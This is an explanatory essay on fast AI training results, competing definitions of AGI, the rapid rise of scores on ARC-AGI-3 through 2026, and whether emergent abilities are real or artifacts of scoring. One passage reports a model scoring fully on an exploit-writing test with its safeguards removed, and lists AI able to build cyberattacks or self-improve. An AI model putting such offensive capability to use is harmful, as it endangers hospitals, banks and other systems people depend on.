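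### Two years of work to save 44 minutes

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips, and the clock stops when the model predicts unseen web text to a fixed standard. The contest started from the design of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, which was released in 2019 and has 124 million weights. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds from a project that uses AI to do AI research.

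The record fell by a factor of 31 in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year. That is roughly twice the common estimates of algorithmic progress in the field, but much of the gain came from catching up with existing techniques. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to techniques they adapted, and only 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest. A few of those original ideas were still important. Muon, a better procedure for updating the weights, has since been used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

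Most of the gains were small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen separate changes, each saving between half a second and four seconds. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used AI tools to estimate how much computation each record took, and found that the amount fell roughly in step with the training time. The contestants mostly found ways to do less arithmetic, which seems to have mattered more than running the same arithmetic faster.

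The official history credits AI agents alongside people for four of the records up to March 2026. METR considers the ideas behind all four fairly shallow but doesn't think they differ much from recent human entries. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

An experiment from May 2026 suggests how much unseen work a record can require. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI coding agents worked for two weeks on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. They lowered the best result by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, after about 10,000 training runs. This work used about 14,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running one chip for more than a year and a half. Nobody has comparable figures for the human contestants, because the public history leaves out failed ideas.

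The finished model is also tiny. Eight chips at full speed can do about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 77 seconds, according to the formula for training time. The 145-day run in the earlier example used roughly 800 million times as much. METR warns that tricks that help at this size may not help large models.

### What the short times have in common

| Case | Clock time | Hardware | Experience | Supplied in advance | Abilities outside the task |
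|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days | 4 TPUs when playing | nearly 5 million games | rules of Go | none |
| AlphaZero, chess | 4 hours to pass Stockfish | 5,064 TPUs | 44 million games in 9 hours | exact rules | none; new network for each game |
| Rudin and colleagues | under 20 minutes | 1 GPU | 34 robot-days | simulator, nine-part score, graded course | none; other robots need new training |
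| Seo and colleagues | 15 minutes | 1 GPU | thousands of robots at once | simulator, hand-designed score | none; copying human movements needs new training |
| Bohlinger and Peters | 46 seconds, plus start-up | 4 GPUs | an eighth of the simulator steps of Seo and colleagues' method | simulator, exact score, terrain heights | none shown |
| AdA | under 9 minutes per new task | – | 100 to 420 simulated years beforehand | simulated world, 25 billion tasks | new tasks in the same world |
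| NanoGPT speedrun | 77 seconds | 8 GPUs | recorded web text | two years of improvements to the code | weak but broad text prediction |

In every case, a computer could produce or read examples very easily and grade them automatically. Chess has exact rules and an undisputed winner. A physics simulator can detect whether a robot has fallen, and a text-prediction program can compare its prediction with the actual next word. Engineers can then shorten the elapsed training time by running more attempts at once, up to the limits of parallel training.

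Many abilities that people associate with general intelligence have no such source of feedback. A program can't run a company 44 million times in an afternoon and see how each attempt turned out, because nobody can reliably simulate one. Mathematics and programming are closer to chess because software can often check a proof or test code, so fast gains are more plausible there.

The table also suggests a trade-off between speed and breadth. The 46-second controller can walk. AdA handles a wide range of tasks within one artificial world, but only after at least a century of simulated practice. The speedrun model covers the broadest subject matter, but it predicts text only about as well as the smallest GPT-2 did in 2019.

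The amount of experience a system needs isn't fixed, though. Bohlinger and Peters's method needed far fewer simulator steps than the one they compared it with, and the speedrun contestants reduced the amount of computation as well as the time. Better methods can reduce the practice needed, and no one knows how far that can go. But people took years to find these methods, through a great deal of trial and error that the winning time doesn't include.

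### What AlphaGo Zero says about faster gains

AlphaGo Zero revived the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson had doubted that a system's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program as evidence against this view. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the design and produced a stronger player, all within a single laboratory and without buying components from a large market of suppliers.

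He also stressed that Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, without recursive self-improvement. He argued that if ordinary engineering could produce gains that fast, a rapid rise didn't require a machine that redesigned itself. He granted that Go is a closed system and that the program was not a general AI, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn the game.

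His summary understates the computing power AlphaGo Zero needed, because the four TPUs he cited were the hardware it played on after training. The two-year figure is a fairer measure of how long the gain took than the three days of the final run, but it leaves out the decades of earlier work on Go programs.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could improve quickly at particular tasks. He was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He said computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another. In his experience, most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and the hard part is managing that complexity. In *How Different AGI Software*, he added that big jumps in innovation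 are rare and that most of the value comes from many small improvements.

The speedrun's half-second gains fit Hanson's description well, but the transformer fits it badly, since this one design change accounts for most of the measured progress in language models up to 2023. Language models are also evidence against his expectation that broad ability would need many different specialised parts, because a single fairly simple design now handles translation, programming and much else. Yudkowsky has since said that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own position was.

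But language models became broad by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It could do so because the rules of Go let it generate all the experience it needed. No set of rules does that for most of what people know, so AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are weak evidence of how long a machine would take to learn the rest.

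## Does a human-level score mean human-level intelligence?

A human-level score shows that a system matches people on one test. What the score proves about the system's intelligence can depend on which definition of intelligence is used. AlphaZero is an easy case, because few people would say that a program that can only play a board game has human intelligence. Language models are harder to judge because they cover a very wide range of subjects, and in September 2026 one needed fewer moves than typical human players in a set of puzzle games that researchers had built to measure what machines still lacked.

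### Four definitions

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. Their formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer program could produce:

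**intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V**

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program. A system would reach human level if its weighted sum across environments equalled a person's. Nobody can calculate either sum, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The lengths also depend on the programming language.

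The AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring skill alone, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or write it into the program themselves. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. If a person reached a certain strength at chess after a thousand games and a program reached the same strength after a million, the two would get equal credit for chess under Legg and Hutter's formula, but Chollet would call the person the more intelligent learner.

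Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes ranking AI systems against people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" the top 1%, while a "superhuman" system beats everyone. The paper grades breadth separately, so it classes AlphaZero as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging.

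*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of mental abilities. Its list of ten broad abilities comes from a theory that psychologists built over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

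| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total depends heavily on which abilities are tested. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, so an examiner who tested only those would have called it nearly human-level in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that the total can hide a serious failure, since a system could score 90 without being able to store any new memories. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the scores don't measure their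 successors.

Companies have defined AGI in more commercial terms. OpenAI's Charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

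### How one system can pass and fail

The verdicts can differ widely, as they do for one small puzzle-solving program. In ARC-AGI-1, a test that Chollet published in 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Researchers at the technology company Cognizant trained a network with 75 million weights from scratch on such puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, a score in the range of far larger language models. Training the network and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one H100 chip. A faster version reached about 44% in 17 minutes.

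The network's abilities are much narrower than its rapid rise from nothing to a respectable reasoning score would suggest. It solves only about 17% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, and has no abilities outside coloured grids. Morris and colleagues would class it as narrow, and it would earn almost no points on the list of ten abilities. The score would also count for less under Chollet's definition, because the engineers designed the network around the layout of the grids and trained it on many altered copies of the example puzzles.

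People can fail these definitions too. Someone with severe amnesia would score close to zero for storing new memories, yet few would deny that this person has human intelligence. The list of ten abilities describes a healthy, well-educated adult. That is a sensible target for engineers, but it is stricter than what human intelligence requires.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test learning by exploration. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a collection of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols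 so that general knowledge would help little.

Each level is scored by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human took on a first attempt by the number the system took, then squaring the result. If the human took 10 actions and the system took 100, the system scores 0.1², or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that doesn't finish the level scores zero. Later levels count for more.

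The score counts only actions in the game, so a system may think for any length of time before each move. The score measures how much experience of the new game the system needed, but not how much training it had beforehand, so it covers only part of Chollet's definition. It also leaves out the cost of the computation, which the foundation publishes alongside the score.

The foundation often states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game can count as solvable even if most people fail it. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. The human standard for each level also comes only from people who completed that level, so failures don't lower it.

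In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the foundation's records to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human average, but an average well below 100% is unsurprising given the foundation's own admission rule.

### From half a percent to 100%

The best AI scores rose very quickly. The table gives results on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation keeps hidden from the public and uses to test commercial models.

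| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | Standard |
| early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | Standard |
| early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% | not stated |
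| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% | not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% | not stated |

Opus 5's result in July was more than a general improvement in efficiency, because it solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Astra's score of 62.7% depends on both the levels it finished and the number of actions it took, so it isn't the share of games Astra solved. A system could score about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human standard, because 1/1.26² is 0.63. It could also get that score by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

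The two September scores come from the same trained model run with different harnesses, which manage what the model can remember between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's own service to preserve the reasoning, and it condenses long records so the model can keep working from them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the setting that asks for no extended reasoning. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting. This suggests that Astra's remaining difficulty in the standard test was mostly keeping track of what it had worked out.

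OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. Human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. It also makes comparisons between companies less fair, because each company's memory features work differently.

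Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the 99.9% score depended on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet had already ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark in July, but he accepted general-purpose settings that are open to every customer, as long as the tester reports them and their cost.

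An experiment in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper shows why he drew the line there. With a harness from Duke University, whose developers had seen a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% came from the people who designed the harness. The adapter's memory features are far more general, and Astra scored close to perfect with them across the whole hidden set.

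The most widely repeated comparison was misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a table with Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two models took the test under different conditions. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for eight weeks.

OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. Business Standard noted that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

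ARC Prize called Astra a step change. With the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and real life mostly doesn't. The organisation also admitted that its researchers had been wrong to predict, before the launch, that machines would still need many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

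Astra cost more than people did. Its run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $470 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which has entries up to 20 November 2026, lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, a pair of models called Astra and Sol. The page doesn't name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so it apparently shows each model's better result, and the November scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%.

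The smaller models on the same page have improved much less. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who saw only its scores on the two older tests might have called it close to human level at abstract reasoning.

### How wide is human level?

"Human level" covers a range of performance, which is wide on many tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who matched the human standard on every level would score 100%, but OpenAI estimates the average tester's score at 48%, and some people failed to finish games. The same system can therefore be above or below human level, depending on which people it is compared with.

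The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to progress from beginner level to champion or top professional level in several fields. Chess programs took about 50 years, draughts programs nearly 40, Go programs at least 30, and programs for the strategy video game StarCraft about 20. Image recognition programs took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

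Yudkowsky has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that people tend to picture a scale of intelligence with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He thought the two would be at almost the same point on a proper scale, which would include mice, chimpanzees and every mind that someone might build. He reasoned that a complex organ depends on many genes working together, and that a sexually reproducing species can maintain such an organ only if nearly every member carries those genes. All healthy people must therefore have essentially the same brain design, with small variations. A machine that improved steadily might spend many years below the human range and then pass through it so fast that observers would think it had jumped.

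The chess record doesn't fit this picture well. A beginner and a world champion have the same kind of brain, but programs took half a century to get from beginner to champion level. Yudkowsky could answer that he was writing about general intelligence, and that chess strength mostly reflects practice and specialised knowledge. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves his claim hard to test, because nobody has measured mice, people and machines on a single scale of general intelligence.

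The AI Impacts figures measure how long researchers took to find better methods and build faster computers, which may differ from how long a single system takes to pass through the whole human range. AlphaZero, for instance, did so at chess in less than four hours of training.

ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent case of AI models quickly crossing the human range. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, so the average person would probably score below 48% on them. If so, the best models went from well below the average tester to above it between early July and early September. This is some evidence that machines can now cross the human range on a new kind of task within months. It isn't evidence that one system learned that fast, because the scores come from separately trained models, and OpenAI says Astra took years of research.

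### What the scores leave out

Critics of AGI claims often point to a lack of lasting learning. Astra works out a new game within minutes, but it does this through in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing memories. They argue that long prompts and search tools only hide the weakness, and fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

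The usual answer is that people also rely on notes. When a session in OpenAI's coding software is too long for Astra to process at once, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of the session. Bostrom's human baseline included an adult's technological aids, so it would be odd to forbid the machine a notebook. But notes help much less with skills that come from practice. A new employee improves over six months in ways that nobody writes down, and an eight-minute puzzle game can't test whether a machine would do the same.

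Transfer, the use of old knowledge in new situations, is also hard to establish from a score. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current models' reasoning is still tied to subjects they know well and in which software can check the answers. It adds that developers can generate millions of puzzles like those in a test and train models on them, whether or not they mean to target the test. The foundation suspects that this happened with the two earlier ARC tests. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' numbering of colours, which its instructions had not mentioned.

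Under Chollet's definition, practice of this kind makes a score weaker evidence of intelligence, because an efficient learner and one that has practiced heavily can get the same result. OpenAI says the settings it used for Astra don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That statement covers the harness but not the training data. The foundation tried to limit the problem by making the hidden games differ from the public ones.

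Reliability is a more practical concern. If a job has 50 steps and a system gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes the job without an error only about 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Accordingly, systems score lower on longer work than on puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a score 5.2 points higher for the newer Astra, so a model with a perfect score in the puzzle games still has considerable room to improve at professional work. Success on AI research tasks is similarly uneven.

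### Does the standard keep moving?

Defenders of the AGI claim reply that critics find a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old one. This reply has some merit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If researchers choose tasks because machines fail at them, the results will always show a gap, even when machines are ahead of people at most other things. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that the gap it measures keeps changing. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that by the time the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the physicist who coined the term AGI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had both said that AGI was already here.

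The foundation can fairly answer that it defined AGI the same way in March and September 2026, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No single test covers "any skill", so passing one doesn't meet the definition. ARC Prize points out that it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But Chollet also said then that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, and it would be inconsistent to accept the warning about a perfect score while ignoring this.

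Publishing a list of requirements makes it harder to change the standard later, because others would notice any additions. Critics can still dispute the list itself. Hendrycks and colleagues set out their tasks in October 2025 so that anyone could grade a new system against them, and they said no system was likely to reach 100% within a year.

For many purposes, a system's particular abilities matter more than whether it counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems able to engineer a pandemic or to attack power grids and banks. Astra, running without its usual safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Such an attack could disable a hospital's computers even if the AI behind it would do poorly on a memory test. The list also includes AI that can do all of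 AI research without human help, and recursive self-improvement could begin with such a system whether or not it counted as AGI.

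## Do capabilities appear suddenly, or do the measurements make them look sudden?

Capabilities sometimes do appear suddenly, but measurements can also make steady improvement look sudden. Some scores jump because the scoring rule gives no credit until a system gets nearly everything right. In other cases, researchers have used finer measures and still found an abrupt change. The abrupt changes documented so far involve narrow skills, such as copying a repeated sequence, rather than intelligence as a whole.

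### Abilities that only the larger models had

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which language models performed at chance level until they reached a certain size, and then did far better. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability.

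One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a collection of exams in 57 subjects, models trained with 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did clearly better.

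Another case shows that emergence makes forecasting difficult, because one model's failure can be poor evidence about how a larger one will do. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its basic design was at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance.

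The charts that show these jumps plot ability against training compute, not time, and each point is a separate model trained from scratch. If an ability appears between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, compute has to grow tenfold to cross that gap. This takes about 17 months at the recent fivefold yearly growth in the largest training runs.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. If the scorer gives credit only when every step is right, then:

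**score = p²⁰**

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The first column shows that the model was already fairly good and made fewer and fewer mistakes, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that it went from hopeless to good.

The researchers tested this explanation on GPT-3 models adding four-digit numbers. Performance rose abruptly with model size when they required the whole answer to be correct, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They also asked many more questions and found that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the task at all, did slightly better than chance. A model with a 60% chance of getting each of 20 steps right completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts, so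 it will almost certainly score zero on a test with a thousand questions.

They then looked at published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For LaMDA, jumps under the second rule disappeared when the researchers scored the probability itself. BIG-Bench has tens of thousands of combinations of test, scoring rule and model family, so anyone searching all of them should expect to find a few sharp jumps by chance.

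### When the jump is still real

The jump in usefulness can still be real even if the critique is right. If a model has to complete 20 steps to transfer money between two banks, and any mistake sends the money to the wrong account, a model that succeeds 1% of the time is useless and one that succeeds 82% of the time might be worth supervising. Other work, such as drafting a long report, has value even when some of it is wrong. So whether raising the per-step accuracy to the 20th power distorts a model's progress or describes it accurately depends on the job.

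Even so, this kind of jump can't happen faster than the underlying improvement allows. Suppose a model starts with an error rate of 20% per step and developers halve that rate every year. Its chance of completing a 20-step task would rise from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% over four years. The rise would look steep on a chart, but it would take years rather than minutes or days. Anyone who had measured the error rate of each step could also predict it.

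Schaeffer and colleagues said they weren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had considered scoring rules as a possible cause of sudden jumps in 2022. They accepted that exact matching could hide gradual gains, but pointed out that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get a long chain of steps right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold.

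Later work has found jumps that remain under smoother scoring rules. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used MMLU and a similar set of Chinese exams to test models at various stages of training. The researchers scored the models on ordinary accuracy and two smooth measures, one of which was the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. All three scores improved sharply once the model's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level.

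There are also tasks that a small network can't do. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule can't help a network with too few. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that all emergence is an artifact of measurement, but the problem is artificial, and it is weak evidence about how many everyday abilities work the same way.

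*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers, changing only the *random seed*, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models generalising well to the longer numbers and others failing.

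The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size might get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and see a sudden jump. Different random seeds could give a nearly straight line. Even on a smooth measure of error, the models still fell into two groups, successes and failures, so individual models did differ in whether they had learned the skill.

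One change was truly abrupt. No model below a minimum size succeeded, and just above that size a distinct group of successful models appeared. But most models succeeded only at a much larger size, so a chart based on single models would put the threshold in the wrong place.

Training hundreds of large language models was too expensive, so the researchers took two small existing ones, replaced part of each with random weights and retrained the models using 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups on MMLU, one of which never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format consistently. Much of the apparent leap in knowledge therefore came from learning the answer format.

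### Grokking

A single network can also seem to understand something suddenly partway through training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks with about 400,000 weights on tables of simple operations, such as division in a number system that wraps around at 97, as the hours on a clock do at 12. They gave the network half of the table and tested it on the rest.

The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it had only memorised them. It showed very little sign that it could fill in the missing half until about step 100,000, and by about step one million it could do so almost perfectly. The researchers named this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

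Grokking is less sudden than it looks in the famous chart, which has a logarithmic time axis. The network made almost no progress on the test for about 100,000 steps, then took up to 900,000 more to reach near-perfect performance. The effect also depends on how scarce the data is. When Power and colleagues gave the network more of the table, its performance on the training and test examples improved closer together in time. In one task, when the network had close to the minimum data it needed, removing another 1% of the training data increased the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

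Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a small transformer on addition that wraps around to zero at 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining the rotations, just as turning a clock hand nine hours and then another five leaves it at two. It does this at five frequencies, and the correct answer is the one that matches the results at all five.

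To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's calculation. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but it became slightly more accurate when they removed everything else.

They could then go back through the training run and measure how much of this method the network had at each point. They found three phases, counted in *epochs*, or passes through the training data:

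| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Score on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | it stores the training answers | low |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | the rotation method grows gradually | still low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | the memorised answers fade | rises abruptly |

The training procedure includes *weight decay*, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. The rotation method gets the same answers with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. The score on new examples jumps only at the end, when the network loses the memorised answers that had been interfering with the rotation method it had already learned. Someone who looked only at that score would think the network learned the method thousands of epochs later than it did.

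This is good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can follow a long, gradual change inside a network. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which learn a great many things at once. The measurements also took a lot of manual work and apply only to this task.

### Skills that appear partway through training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden gains in Pythia, a family of public language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They examined models of 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text.

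The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Larger models usually jumped earlier, but models of the same size did so at quite different times, and some of the smaller ones never did.

The leap seems to come from a change in *attention*, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words influence the next one. To continue a repeated sequence, the model has to attend to the right earlier position among many wrong ones. When the researchers inserted the attention patterns from just after the leap into the copy of the model from just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the missing ability, so it already had nearly everything else the task required.

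The change here was fast in time as well as sharp on a chart. For most of the 143,000-step run, the developers saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps. If the run took 100 days, the skill would have appeared within about 17 hours, the time between copies, and perhaps much less. A narrow ability can therefore appear within hours during a training run that takes months.

It doesn't follow that general intelligence could appear in the same way. If a model learned a thousand such skills at random times over 100 days, it would gain about ten a day, and its overall ability would rise quite smoothly. A sudden rise to human level would require many skills to depend on the same missing piece. This is conceivable, because some skills, such as learning from examples in a prompt, help with many tasks. But nobody has shown that one thing a network learns late in training can close most of the gap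 in ability between a weak model and an adult human.

### Can researchers see a jump coming?

Pretraining loss falls quite predictably as developers use more compute, so researchers have tried to predict abilities from it, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on such predictions for particular tasks. A simple linear relationship fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

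*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when models learn from the same data, their loss corresponds closely to their abilities, even if they differ in size and design. This is useful within a single project, but less useful for comparing models from different companies, which don't use the same data. Forecasters also can't know the loss at which a new ability will appear if no model has reached it yet. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as an unsolved problem.

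Measurements inside a network might give earlier warning of a jump. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their method couldn't predict when a jump would come, because they had to study the finished network to know what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes studying the finished network first as the usual procedure.

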